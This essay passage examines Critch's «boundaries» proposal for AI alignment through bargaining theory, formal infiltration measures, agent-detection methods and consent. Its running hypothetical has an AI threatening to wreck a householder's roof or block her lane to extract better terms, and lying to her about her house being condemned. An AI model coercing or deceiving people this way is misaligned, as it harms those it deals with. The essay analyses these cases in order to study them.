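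The economist James Buchanan tried to do without such claims. In Econlib's *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty*, he explains how property and law might emerge from self-interest without assuming that people start out equal. He thought the facts could refute a theory that assumed equality. On his approach, stronger parties can expect better terms, which is what Ana has to fear.

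The veil argument can still have some force for an AI without morality if the AI is unsure of its own future. Suppose a rule against threats lowers its payoff by 1.5 whenever it is the stronger party and raises it by 1.5 whenever it is the weaker. Leaving aside losses from conflict, the AI gains from the rule if it expects to be the weaker party more than half the time and if keeping the rule now makes others more likely to keep it later. So the AI has a selfish reason to leave Ana's roof alone if it expects to meet many stronger AIs, but not if it expects to remain the stronger party.

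### Escalation, and rules that reward threats less

In a comment on Critch's post, Vladimir Nesov suggested that a fallback may itself be another bargain. Parties first try to trade with every boundary respected. If that fails, they escalate and negotiate again with tighter, less comfortable boundaries, and they repeat this each time negotiation fails.

In a two-round version of the roof example, if the deal fails, the AI and Ana bargain over whether it will spare her roof. Sparing it produces nothing to share, so their payoffs add up to 0, and their fallbacks are (−1, −4). The Nash solution is (1.5, −1.5), meaning that Ana gives the AI 1.5 to leave her roof alone. Those figures become the fallbacks for the original deal, which again gives 6.5 and 3.5. The extra round doesn't protect her, because her payoff depends on where escalation actually stops. An inner boundary that nobody can breach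 is therefore worth more to her than several outer ones that give way.

Nesov thinks this process would end with one agent pushing the world into a state in which the other can no longer judge what is good for it, rather than with one agent destroying the other. He considers this the least acceptable result for boundaries, though not the worst overall, since it could even have high utility. He thinks failed AI alignment would probably end with every human boundary ignored and the world worthless. In some imaginable successes, the AI would also ignore every human boundary, but to bring about the best outcome for humanity, as an AI with shared values and no respect for boundaries might.

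Other writers have looked for division rules that would give threats less influence. Under Adam and Ehud Kalai's "coco" value (short for cooperative and competitive), the players maximise their total, then adjust the shares according to how well each would do in a contest to outscore the other. Critch objected that this only works if players can transfer utility. John Wentworth replied that money would work if the stakes are small enough that each extra unit is worth about the same. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that the stakes are not small in the games that matter most, such as superintelligences deciding what to do with the universe.

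Diffractor shows in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that the coco value rewards threats even when the stakes are small. A player who acquires a costless way to do 1,000 dollars' worth of harm can demand 500 dollars for not using it, so everyone has an incentive to invent more harmful weapons. Diffractor's alternative is to count only fallbacks that each side would actually choose if talks broke down, given what the other would do. The AI would lose 1 and gain nothing by wrecking the roof, so it would not do it. The fallbacks therefore return to (0, 0), and Ana gets 5.

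Diffractor acknowledges that a game can have many such fallbacks, with no obvious way to choose among them, and that the idea is hard to extend beyond two players. A commenter added that an agent choosing its whole policy in advance might well decide to carry out its threats, which would make the threats realistic.

The proposal also helps only against threats that would leave the threatener worse off if carried out. Suppose the AI could bulldoze the house and use the land, gaining 3 while Ana loses 4. It would do this if talks failed, so the fallbacks are (3, −4), and the split gives the AI 8.5 and Ana 1.5. No rule about bluffing will help her here, so she needs a boundary that holds.

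Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, studied the resources used in preparing threats. In their model, two agents claim the same land and divide their labour between guns and production. Guns improve an agent's odds in a fight, and so its fallback, but leave less to share. The agents then divide the land by a rule they both know beforehand. The paper compares three such rules. The table applies them to Ana's roof, assuming that neither side can pay the other out of savings, so the most either can get from the deal is 10.

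| Rule | How it divides the 10 units | AI | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the surplus | Equal gains over the fallbacks | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Each goes the same fraction of the way from its fallback to its best possible result | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Equal sacrifice | Each falls equally short of its best possible result | 5 | 5 |

Anbarci and colleagues found that when the two agents are alike, both do best under equal sacrifice, because it gives them the least reason to arm. They conclude that norms against threats can have real effects even among people who keep their weapons. But when the agents are very different, or the disputed land matters little, no rule is best for both. A very powerful AI and a single householder are very different, so the AI may not want to adopt the rule that would protect her. The protection in the table also depends on Ana being unable to pay. If she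 has savings to hand over, the AI's best possible result rises to 14 and hers to 11, and all three rules give the AI 6.5 and Ana 3.5.

A different approach keeps the split the same but makes failure less harmful. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes giving an AI negotiator an extra goal it cares about as much as the original. Ana's agent might treat losing a worthless garden ornament as just as bad as losing her roof. If the other side's AI believes this, it can threaten the ornament instead, and Ana loses only the ornament if talks break down. The method doesn't require anyone to decide what a fair starting point is, and it doesn't harm the other side, but for the same reason Ana would still pay the 1.5.

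### What boundaries add to property rights

The economists Esteban and Sakovics had already described a fallback as the outcome of a presumably wasteful interaction after disagreement. That outcome depends on the "disagreement game" the parties then play, and Critch suggests the game should be "go home and do your own thing". Ordinary property rights already set this fallback for a house. Critch's proposal also covers a person's body and mind, which are not covered by title deeds, and parties such as states that have no court above them.

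For the lane, though, property law is more useful. Schmidtz (2018) points out in *Property* that easements, nuisance law and zoning have always limited an owner's control in the Anglo-American tradition, although the jurist William Blackstone described property as one man's "sole and despotic dominion" over a thing. An easement is a right to use someone else's land for a particular purpose, such as reaching one's own, and a court could ask whether Ana has one. Critch's questions about walls, conventions and hypothetical agreements don't settle whether a home includes a way in and out, who should keep a boundary that someone drew by force, or what anyone can fall back on when the disputed thing has never had an owner.

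The lane matters because Ana's fallback is the life she can lead at home, and the fence protects only part of that life. Suppose the AI threatens to put a gate across the lane if she refuses its terms, and that building and maintaining the gate would leave the AI 1 unit worse off and Ana 4 units worse off. The fallbacks are again (−1, −4), and she gets 3.5, as she did when it threatened her roof.

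## Critch's formal definition of a boundary and the objections to it

A boundary can determine each side's fallback position only if both sides can tell where it is, and the boundary of a mind or a bacterium is harder to locate than that of a house. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch tries to define boundaries using only probability and causation. The definition doesn't mention ownership or anyone's preferences, so in principle agents with very different values could apply it to the same thing and get the same answer.

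Critch defines living systems, a term he stretches to cover humanity as a whole. A living system is (a) a part of the world with (b) a boundary that approximately separates its interior, the viscera, from everything else. (c) Some features of the boundary carry influence outward and others carry it inward, and (d) the boundary and viscera together make decisions in a way that maintains these four properties.

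### Four parts of the world

Critch models the world as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The state at time *t* contains every detail of the world, and a fixed transition rule gives the probability of each possible state at time *t* + 1. He knows that this leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, but doesn't think the omissions make the concept useless.

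He then splits the state into four parts. For a bacterium, the viscera *V* are the contents of the cell. The active boundary *A* is the part of the surface controlled mainly by the inside, such as the tail it swims with. The passive boundary *P* is the part controlled mainly by the outside, such as the receptors that react to sugar. The environment *E* is everything else in the universe. The four parts must account for the whole world and count nothing twice, so someone who knew all four could reconstruct the full state. They don't have to be separate regions of space, because each is a function of that state.

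If the boundary is perfect, sugar in the water (*E*) affects the receptors (*P*), the receptors affect the inside (*V*), the inside moves the tail (*A*), and the tail moves the water. From one moment to the next, *E* has no direct effect on *V* or *A*, and *V* has no direct effect on *E* or *P*. Critch calls *A* and *P* together an "approximate directed Markov blanket", approximate because real boundaries leak and directed because influence comes in and goes out by different channels.

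### Measuring the leaks

Infiltration measures how much the environment tells us about a system's next state beyond what the system's present state already tells us. Write I(*X* ; *Y* | *Z*) for the conditional mutual information, which is the number of bits by which learning *Y* reduces the uncertainty about *X* for someone who already knows *Z*. Critch's two measures are then:

Infiltration = Agg over *t* of I(*V*ₜ₊₁, *A*ₜ₊₁ ; *E*ₜ | *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ)

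Exfiltration = Agg over *t* of I(*P*ₜ₊₁, *E*ₜ₊₁ ; *V*ₜ | *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ, *E*ₜ)

"Agg" stands for some way of combining the values at all the different moments into one number, such as an average or a maximum.

Suppose a cell sits in water that is equally likely to be salty or fresh, so *E* is a fair bit, with *V*, *A* and *P* fixed. The cell's next interior state is also one bit. With probability *q*, a leak makes this bit equal to *E*. Otherwise, something inside the cell sets it to 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the water is. The interior bit therefore equals *E* with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)/2 = (1 + *q*)/2.

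Someone who doesn't know the water has 1 bit of uncertainty about the interior bit. Someone who knows the water has H((1 + *q*)/2) bits of uncertainty, where H(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*). The infiltration is the difference, 1 − H((1 + *q*)/2).

| Chance that the leak decides (*q*) | Chance that inside matches outside | Infiltration in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.007 |
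| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

As *q* decreases, the measured infiltration falls much faster than the water's influence. At *q* = 0.1, the water determines the cell's state one time in ten, but the infiltration is less than a hundredth of a bit. Over a thousand steps with fresh coin flips each time, the water would determine about a hundred outcomes, and total infiltration would be about 7 bits. So even a limit as low as 0.01 bits per step allows a good deal of outside control.

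The choice of aggregate also matters. If a cell is sealed for 999 steps and fully open for one, its average infiltration is 0.001 bits and its maximum is 1 bit. This cell is better protected than the one with the small constant leak if we use the average, but far worse if we use the maximum. Critch leaves the choice open. The maximum seems closer to what people want from a boundary around a body, since one step may be enough to kill, but it also lets a single harmless accident determine the score.

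### Decisions that keep a system going

Critch connects leaks to decisions through what he calls a decision rule, which is any function that takes the present *V*, *A* and *P* and gives probabilities for the next *V* and *A*. The rule does not take *E* as an input, but the world's real transition probabilities may depend on it. A decision rule can therefore describe the system exactly only if *E* makes no difference to the next *V* and *A* once the present *V*, *A* and *P* are known, which means there is no infiltration.

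One measure Critch suggests for the error of an imperfect fit is the average extra surprise from predicting with the rule instead of the real probabilities. In the leaky cell, the best rule that ignores the water gives each value of the interior bit a probability of one half. Its average extra surprise is 1 − H((1 + *q*)/2) bits, which equals the infiltration. In general, infiltration is the smallest average error that any decision rule can achieve by this measure.

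A rule that fits well isn't necessarily wise, because fit measures only how well the rule predicts what the system will do. But property (d) requires the rule to keep fitting over a long interval, which happens only if infiltration stays low and the system's own choices don't destroy its boundary or the process that makes those choices. Critch admits that this is somewhat circular, since the rule has to perpetuate the conditions under which it describes the system well. He thinks such systems deserve attention because those that perpetuate themselves last longer and so become more common.

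A matching rule for the surroundings, the situation rule, predicts the next *P* and *E* from the present *A*, *P* and *E*. It fits well if exfiltration is low and the environment remains hospitable enough for the arrangement to continue. Critch offers this as a possible definition of having a niche, and says that an organism survives only if both rules remain valid.

Critch also uses decision rules to distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. He imagines two paramecia (single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA) named Alex and Bailey. If Alex opens its membrane in a way that lets Bailey keep following its decision rule, and Bailey then opens its own membrane under that rule, the DNA crosses a boundary without violating it.

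"Any function" is a very wide class, however, and a rock comes close to meeting all four conditions. It has an inside and a surface, its next state depends very little on anything that hasn't yet reached the surface, and the rule "stay as you are" predicts it extremely well for thousands of years. To exclude it, someone would have to limit the rules to those that count as making decisions. Critch mentions candidates, such as a rule that updates beliefs and then picks at random among nearly optimal actions, but he treats the choice as unimportant for his purposes.

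### What the measure misses

When the warehouse AI lies to Ana about the city condemning her house, she hears the lie through her ears, which belong to *P*. Once we know the state of her ears and brain, knowing what the city really plans doesn't help us predict what she will think next. The lie therefore adds no infiltration, and neither would a true warning in the same words. Whether a lie is a violation depends on an account of consent and deception that the formula doesn't contain.

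The definition of exfiltration has a similar gap. If the AI works out from Ana's face how much she would accept for the house, the information left through *A*, the channel she mainly controls, so it doesn't count as exfiltration, even if she was trying hard to look indifferent.

The gate across Ana's lane adds no infiltration, because she learns of it by seeing it. But it could affect the other half of Critch's definition, the situation rule. A house without access to food is not a hospitable environment, and if Ana starves, she stops perpetuating herself as a system. Short of that, the definition sets no threshold for how much worse her environment may become before someone has wronged her.

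Infiltration also depends on the length of a time step. Suppose a poison takes a tenth of a second to pass through a cell's membrane. If each step lasts a second, the poison may be outside at one step and inside at the next, which counts as infiltration. If each step lasts a millionth of a second, the poison spends many steps in the membrane, where it is part of *P*, and it enters the viscera from there without any infiltration. The measure rises only later, when the dying cell can't maintain its membrane. Critch says that a future version could add a parameter for time resolution and that he doesn't consider it crucial. In this example, though, the time resolution determines whether the formula registers the poisoning when it happens.

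### Cartesian frames and active inference

Critch compares his formalism to Cartesian frames extended over time. Scott Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames in 2020. A Cartesian frame lists the options open to an agent and the possible environments, and gives the world that results from each combination. It treats the agent as a single unit, while Critch divides it into boundary and viscera. He avoids the word "agent" because living systems that have preferences often don't pursue goals in an organised way.

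Critch's definition is also related to active inference, neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory. Friston's free energy principle is, roughly, that anything that persists behind a Markov blanket behaves as if it were keeping its sensations unsurprising according to an internal model of the world. Critch found Friston's writing unclear about what counts as a decision or an action, and built his own version on computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal diagrams. After finishing his second draft, he discovered a 2022 textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston with a diagram nearly identical to his.

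Critch disagrees with proponents of the free energy principle about what the system inside a Markov blanket is doing. They describe it as minimising free energy, an upper bound on surprise. Critch thinks many organisms settle for what is good enough instead of optimising. He also thinks the theory leaves out how organisms can bargain with one another to save energy and spend it on other things they want. He expects organisms to exist because they perpetuate their own decision-making, which isn't the same as avoiding surprise. The disagreement affects the alignment target, because an AI that respected organisms as minimisers of surprise might reasonably conclude that a person would be best off in a quiet, dark room.

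### Action, perception and the clock

Garrabrant commented under Critch's post that it was his favourite thing on LessWrong that year. He agreed that a boundary screens the inside from the outside, and said the post had shown him that the direction of influence matters. But he doubted that a boundary divides neatly into action and perception. He would define the active part as the smallest part that carries all the information from the viscera, and the perceptive part as the smallest that carries all the information from the environment. The two might then overlap, as when a hand feeling its way along a wall both acts and perceives.

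Critch replied that one could divide the boundary into very fine features and use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to work out whether the inside or the outside controls each feature more. Each feature would then belong to either *A* or *P*, but not both. Garrabrant accepted that this gives a division by definition, but doubted that the categories are natural, since some features seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. The disagreement matters more for features near the line between *A* and *P* than for infiltration of a whole system from a distance, which it hardly affects. Moving a feature from *A* to *P* changes whether a direct outside influence on it counts as infiltration. For example, someone who grabs Ana's hand infiltrates her if the hand belongs to *A*, but only gives her a sensation if it belongs to *P*.

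Garrabrant also had doubts about the formalism's treatment of time. He thinks time and boundaries are both mostly about one set of facts screening off another, so a theory of boundaries shouldn't start from a ready-made clock. Another commenter noted that a question and answer between two of Critch's systems take at least three steps. The message goes from the first system's *A* to the second's *P*, then to the second's *A*, perhaps through its *V*, and then back to the first's *P*. In the usual models of agents, both act and both see the result within one round. How long a conversation takes in the formalism depends on how the modeller divides time, the same weakness that the poisoned cell example showed. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes a general theory of agency, uses networks without a common clock. It treats Markov blankets as redescriptions of dependencies in time and bases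 agency on other things.

### Things that move

*Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Demski 2023) presents an argument by Sam Eisenstat that at first seems fatal. A Markov blanket in the usual sense is a set of nodes in a diagram of causes and effects. In a purely physical model, each node might be the contents of one small region of space during one moment. Suppose Ana leaves home and turns left if it is raining and right if it isn't. The diagram has to cover both cases with the same nodes. A blanket around both routes includes a lot of empty street, while one around only the regions where she is certain to be no longer contains her after she turns. Almost anything worth calling an agent reacts to its surroundings in this way.

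A less physical diagram could have a node for "Ana at nine o'clock", wherever she is. Demski points out that this diagram already contains the agent, so we don't need a Markov blanket to find her.

John Wentworth replied that Demski was using the term too narrowly, because the variables in a blanket don't have to be nodes of the diagram. The temperature of Ana's skin and the light falling on it can serve as variables, and they can be defined from the physical state without knowing in advance where her skin will be. Demski largely accepted this and added to the post's title that the claim holds unless the blankets are non-causal.

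Critch's own definition was less exposed to the argument from the start, because his *V*, *A*, *P* and *E* are functions of the whole state of the world and can follow Ana down either street. But Demski reports, after talking to Eisenstat, that variables defined this way no longer inherit their causal relations from the diagram, and Critch needs causal relations to distinguish input from output. Another commenter suggested building a simplified causal model on top of the physical one, with a map that matches interventions at one level to interventions at the other. That might restore the causal relations, but someone still has to supply the map that picks Ana out of the physical details, and an AI meant to respect her boundary needs that map before it can compute anything.

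### Watching and intervening

Infiltration depends on both a mechanism and a probability distribution over histories. When the cell's leak is fully open, the inside always copies the water. Infiltration is then 1 bit if the water is salty half the time, and about 0.011 bits if it is salty one time in a thousand. If the water never changes, infiltration is zero, even though the hole in the membrane is just as large.

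In Critch's formalism, the laws of the world and an initial state determine the probability distribution over histories, so there may be only one correct distribution for the actual universe. Anyone computing infiltration in practice, however, has to choose one. A pattern drifting alone through an empty simulated world shows almost no infiltration however we divide it into inside and outside, because nothing ever happens to it. To test whether it has a real boundary, we would have to include histories in which other things collide with it, and decide which collisions are realistic. The more direct method is to intervene, for example by changing the water around a cell and seeing whether the cell changes.

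In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) base their method for finding agents on interventions of this sort. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In their smallest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. Because of ice, it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If the experimenters change the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two figures swap, and a mouse that has had a chance to learn this adapts by going left.

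The experimenters can also identify the mouse's goal. They make getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, then change how slippery the ice is. The mouse no longer adapts, so it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

This test excludes the rock that nearly met Critch's definition. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe and wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The test also excludes a thermostat, which would keep switching the heater the same way if the heater began to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers, taken together, pass. In general, the test excludes a trained AI policy that no longer learns, but includes the training process that produced it. This may be too strict for a rule about whose boundaries deserve respect, because an AI's claim to respect would depend heavily on whether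 its developers had switched learning off.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms correctly identify which variables are decisions, which are goals and which agent each belongs to, under five assumptions. Two of these are that every agent responds optimally to every change and that the experimenters can make each variable depend on its causes in any way they like. Neither holds for Ana, and an AI that rearranged the consequences of her actions to find out whether she is an agent would already be interfering with her life. The method is more promising in simulations and software, where such experiments are easy to run and mostly harmless.

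### Whether boundaries belong to the world or to a model

Kenton and colleagues note that their result depends on which variables the modeller puts in the diagram. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalise this in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. On the standard account they start from, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals and adapts its behaviour to them. They argue that each of these four properties depends on a prior choice, which they call a reference frame. For the boundary, they borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of someone holding a stick, which may be part of the person or part of their surroundings depending on what the person is doing. In a learning program, the agent might include the whole neural network and its random-number generator, or only the network's last few layers, and quantities such as the best policy can change with that choice.

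*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depends on a frame of reference, it is a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. This describes the view accurately but doesn't refute it. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and speed limits still work because everybody measures speed relative to the road. The question for boundaries is whether people and AI systems would settle on the same frame without anybody having to write it down.

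In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues question what a Markov blanket is. In Pearl's work, a blanket is a set of variables in a statistical model that is enough to predict some others. The literature on active inference treats it as a real edge in the world, where an organism or a mind stops. Bruineberg and colleagues call the first a Pearl blanket and the second a Friston blanket, and they compare the difference to that between a map and the territory. Pearl blankets are well understood but don't settle where a mind ends, while Friston blankets settle it only with extra assumptions about reality, and the answer then depends mostly on those assumptions.

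*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), a commentary on their article, adds that someone who intervenes on the world also needs a picture of their own boundary to tell which changes they caused. It concludes that the blanket depends on the observer.

Critch seems to treat boundaries as part of the world itself, rather than part of a model of it. He stresses that his variables aren't a simplified description, and that together they "describe literally everything in the world". But nobody will ever compute infiltration from a complete description of the world. An actual calculation would use a model with a few chosen variables, so its result would describe that model. His definition also contains the extra assumptions that Bruineberg and colleagues look for, including the four functions that carve up the world, the length of the time step, the class of decision rules and the method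 of aggregation.

Defenders of Markov blankets can reply that we shouldn't expect a general theory of agents to yield one boundary for each case. Critch's own examples overlap, since a cell lies inside a person, who lives inside a fence, inside a national border. He also claims only that boundaries have a "(relatively) objective or intersubjectively verifiable meaning". An alignment target doesn't need more than that, so the philosophical objection weakens the proposal only to a limited extent. But it does mean that proponents must show that observers with different models draw nearly the same line when they look at the same thing.

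### Finding agents in data

The closest thing to a test of this is the algorithm in Beck and Ramstead's *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), which looks for boundaries in raw data. It labels every observed element, such as a particle, as part of an object, its boundary or the environment. The labels can change over time, but an element must be part of the boundary before it can pass from the object to the environment. The algorithm fits a simple model in which the object and the environment influence each other only through the boundary, and alternately adjusts the labels and the model until they agree. Because the labels can change, it can follow an object that replaces its material, such as a flame or a living cell, which also answers Eisenstat's argument in practice.

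They tested the new algorithm on four simulations. The first was Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging steel ball hits one end of a row of balls and the ball at the other end swings out. An older method with fixed labels always found one object, centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm usually gave one of two answers. In the more common one, the object is whichever balls are moving, on either side, and the boundary is whichever balls are colliding at that instant, so most of the time no ball belongs to the boundary. In the other, the boundary is the row of stationary balls, the ball on one side is the object, and the ball on the other side is the environment.

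For a burning fuse, the algorithm usually marked the flame as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary. Sometimes it picked the burned part of the fuse instead, though the flame scored higher on the algorithm's own measure of how well a model explains the data. The third simulation was the Lorenz system, a single point that moves chaotically around two centres. The algorithm labelled the point as an object when it was near one centre and as environment when it was near the other. In the last simulation, a swarm of particles gathered into something like a cell. The algorithm could identify up to 11 objects and found five: the initial disorder, an early and a late form of the membrane, and a loose and a tight form of the nucleus.

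A person can see the sense in each of these answers, but an AI that used them to decide what to leave alone would have a boundary between the cell's nucleus and its membrane, another between the membrane's youth and its maturity, and none around the cell. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that a Markov blanket shows only one of exponentially many possible ways to divide a system. They choose the labels that give the simplest description of the whole, and they claim no deeper significance for the result. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the algorithm to product design, likewise says that the algorithm finds whichever blanket the data support best, without guidance about what that blanket should mean or do. The simplest description of Ana's street might well treat her and her neighbours as a single object.

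*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots* (Pearson, 2026) starts instead from things that look like organisms and tests whether their edges are Markov blankets. The spots come from a simulation of two reacting chemicals. They feed on one of the chemicals, grow, divide, compete and die. Friston has argued that blankets should arise wherever influences are short-range, as they are here. Pearson measured the average concentration inside each spot and in a ring just outside it, across about 96,000 observations, and tested how much information one gives about the other once the state of the boundary is known.

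Without information about the boundary, the dependence between inside and outside was 0.075 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Knowing the flow of chemicals across the boundary raised the dependence to 0.130 nats, when it should have lowered it, ideally to zero. The flow depends on the difference between inside and outside, so if we know, for example, that the difference is 3 and the inside is at 7, we also know that the outside is at 4. Knowing the concentration at the boundary itself lowered the dependence by only about a fifth.

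When Pearson used a thicker boundary, a band of the surrounding fluid about as wide as the spot's radius, almost no dependence remained between the spot and whatever lay beyond the band. He then ran the same test on empty patches of fluid of the same size, and a thinner band was enough.

Pearson's test compares inside and outside at one instant, while Critch asks what the outside adds to a forecast of the inside's next state, so the failure of the thin boundary doesn't refute Critch's definition. The success of the thick boundary is a bigger problem for it. Wherever influence travels at a limited speed, a thick enough band will screen any region from its surroundings, even an arbitrary patch, as the poisoned cell suggested. Low infiltration is then necessary for a boundary worth respecting but does very little to identify one. The definition must rely mostly on property (d), that the system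 makes decisions that preserve itself, and that property is its least precise part.

In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, Zarncke (2025) used a program to look for agents specifically. The program groups variables that carry information about one another, then checks whether each group has a blanket, allowing for a small leak. If the check fails, it tries again with fewer groups. Finally, it sorts each group's variables into input, output and internal variables. Zarncke ran it on simulated agents, which were simple state machines sharing an environment.

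When agents shared resources or interacted in other ways, the program quickly merged them into one, because agents that affect each other aren't independent. It also merged agents that behaved identically, such as separate solar panels responding to the same sun. Some decision theorists would welcome this second result. Critch notes that under functional decision theory, an agent thinks of itself as a function that may run in several places and draws its boundary around all of them. He thinks this only moves the problem of drawing boundaries from physical space into the space of algorithms. Merging is a serious error in a rule meant to protect individuals, and it would be most likely where people cooperate closely or have similar habits.

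Zarncke says that the method can't yet find agents in real-world data. It needs many samples, it misclassifies variables that rarely change, and a hidden common cause can make its results wrong. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026), which groups AI agents by the mutual information between their internal states, similarly warns that high mutual information may come from a common input or shared labels as well as from direct contact.

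The method also requires access to the agents' insides. Zarncke expects it to be most useful for AI systems, because their developers have that access, and says that we certainly can't look into humans. Critch's formula has the same requirement, because infiltration is what the environment adds for someone who already knows *V*. The warehouse AI would need a complete record of what is going on inside Ana to calculate exactly how much it infiltrates her. Getting that record would be exfiltration unless she gave it to the AI through her own channels.

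## The boundary of a human being and when crossing it is a violation

An AI that can't calculate how much it infiltrates Ana could still follow a cruder rule about where her boundary is. Her skin, her mind, the information she keeps private, her home and the tools she relies on are all plausible places to draw it. In most ordinary cases the choice among them makes no difference, but it matters when something is hers without being part of her body, or when she can't speak for herself.

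### Where a person's boundary runs

Skin is the easiest boundary to identify. If a stranger cuts Ana, he has crossed it, and nobody needs to know her preferences to see that. But if she has a pacemaker and someone across the street reprograms it by radio, her skin is unbroken, and radio waves pass through it all day anyway. Tracking influence, as Critch does, works better here, because the attacker's signal affects her next heartbeat and ordinary broadcasts don't. However, her cardiologist adjusts the device with the same kind of signal, and measuring the signal won't show which of them had her permission.

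Ana's phone is outside her skin, though it may hold more of her past than she can recall. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* uses Markov blankets to argue that the mind's boundary is nested and sometimes includes objects around the person. It argues against the philosophers Chalmers and Hohwy, who hold that perception and action separate the mind from its surroundings. If the paper is right, reading Ana's phone is close to reading her memory. The same would be true if the phone belonged to her employer, who may be entitled to take it back and look through the work messages on it. Both phones play the same role in her thinking, so we can distinguish them only by a rule about ownership.

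Private information can be even further from her body. If someone copies Ana's medical record from a hospital's computer, nothing in or around her changes and no information leaves her at that moment, so Critch's measure of exfiltration would be zero. People still regard the copying as a serious violation because they think she has a claim over who sees the record. The boundary of a home also depends on a person's rights. A hotel room's walls are the same an hour before and an hour after checkout, but the guest no longer has the right to keep others out.

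A commenter under *«Boundaries», Part 3a* asked about cases where a boundary appears or fades. A baby acquires boundaries gradually, perhaps having none just before conception and full ones at age 10, 15 or 20. Under a physical definition, a fetus has its own skin and is inside a woman with hers. Under an informational definition, they are two systems that constantly influence each other. Neither definition helps decide what to do when the mother refuses an operation that the fetus needs. Critch's definition allows one living system to be inside another but doesn't rank them, so people have to decide what each is entitled to, and they disagree deeply.

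A small child's boundary is easy to find, but it is hard to say who controls it. A father who grabs his daughter as she runs towards a road crosses her boundary by any definition and completely overrides her decision, yet almost everyone would blame him if he held back. Judging such cases also requires a rule about who may decide for the child, on which matters and until what age.

The same commenter asked how to think about a person who loses agency over years of dying. An unconscious patient's body still breathes and fights infection, so it may still meet Critch's definition of a living system that makes decisions to maintain itself. If it does, cutting into the patient can still be a violation. But none of those bodily decisions amounts to consenting to surgery or refusing it, so someone else has to decide for the patient.

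The commenter's last case is two people locked in a tiny closet, who can't keep any personal space. The commenter concludes that we should ask which boundaries work for a given situation and goal, instead of starting from fixed ones. Another reader replied that boundaries aren't things people set at all. Both have a point, because the closet removes the customary distance around each person but leaves their skin where it was. Some contact is still forbidden even when people are this crowded. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), passengers on a packed subway car can't help bumping into one another, but Jones deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door to make him late for his interview. The crowding doesn't excuse Jones, because he chose to bump his rival.

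### What makes a crossing a violation

In Critch's example, two paramecia can exchange DNA without a violation because each opens its own membrane under its own decision rule. Duettmann's version of the test allows only "endogenously opened" channels, those opened from within. In *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches*, she pairs it with the familiar norms that protect people's physical boundaries by forbidding violence and their cognitive boundaries by requiring informed consent.

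The test handles surgery best. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple uses surgery to explain why he wants "boundary protocols", which are recognised ways of opening a boundary. Without them, a zealous protector of boundaries would stop the surgeon's blade at the patient's skin, and the patient could do nothing about it. He thinks Critch's full vision of such protocols would be better than his own plan, but he doesn't see how to work out the mathematics.

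A person who opens a boundary by consenting must also be able to close it again. *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* (Sun 2025) describes a video of a woman, Jessica, who is about to swing into a canyon with a hundred-metre fall. Her boyfriend repeatedly counts down from five, but she can't make herself jump. Eventually she says she no longer wants to and doesn't want him to push her. If he pushed her anyway, he couldn't excuse it by saying that she had agreed to the trip. A patient under anaesthetic can't change her mind, so her surgeon has to act on a decision she made hours ago and guess what she would say about anything unexpected.

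An open channel isn't enough to make a crossing acceptable. When Ana holds out her hand for a handshake, she opens a channel, and a man with a pin hidden in his palm uses that channel for something she didn't open it for. So the test has to include the purpose and limits of the opening as well as whether the channel was open. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, uses the name "Gate Opener" for the picture of consent that comes from thinking only about the consenter's autonomy. A gate is a poor model of a handshake because an open gate lets anything through.

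Breathing shows this more clearly, because Ana's lungs open many times a minute and a poisonous gas would reach her blood through a channel her own body opened. If a violation depended only on who opened the channel, poisoning her this way wouldn't count as one. But we can't count everything she inhales without asking for it as a violation either, because that would include other people's breath. One reader of Dalrymple's dialogue asked which toxins, and how much of them, a person may feed someone before it becomes a violation. The reader considered the carbon dioxide in one's breath, a little alcohol, and a lot of alcohol, and couldn't find one rule that covered them all.

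Sunlight enters Ana's skin although nobody opened a channel for it, so on a literal reading it violates her boundary. It is natural to count only crossings that some agent causes. Almost all theorists of coercion make a similar restriction, requiring that a person or group, and not mere circumstances, do the coercing (Kiener, *Coercion*, Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Under this restriction sunlight is not a violation, but an AI that points floodlights at Ana's bedroom window all night is still covered.

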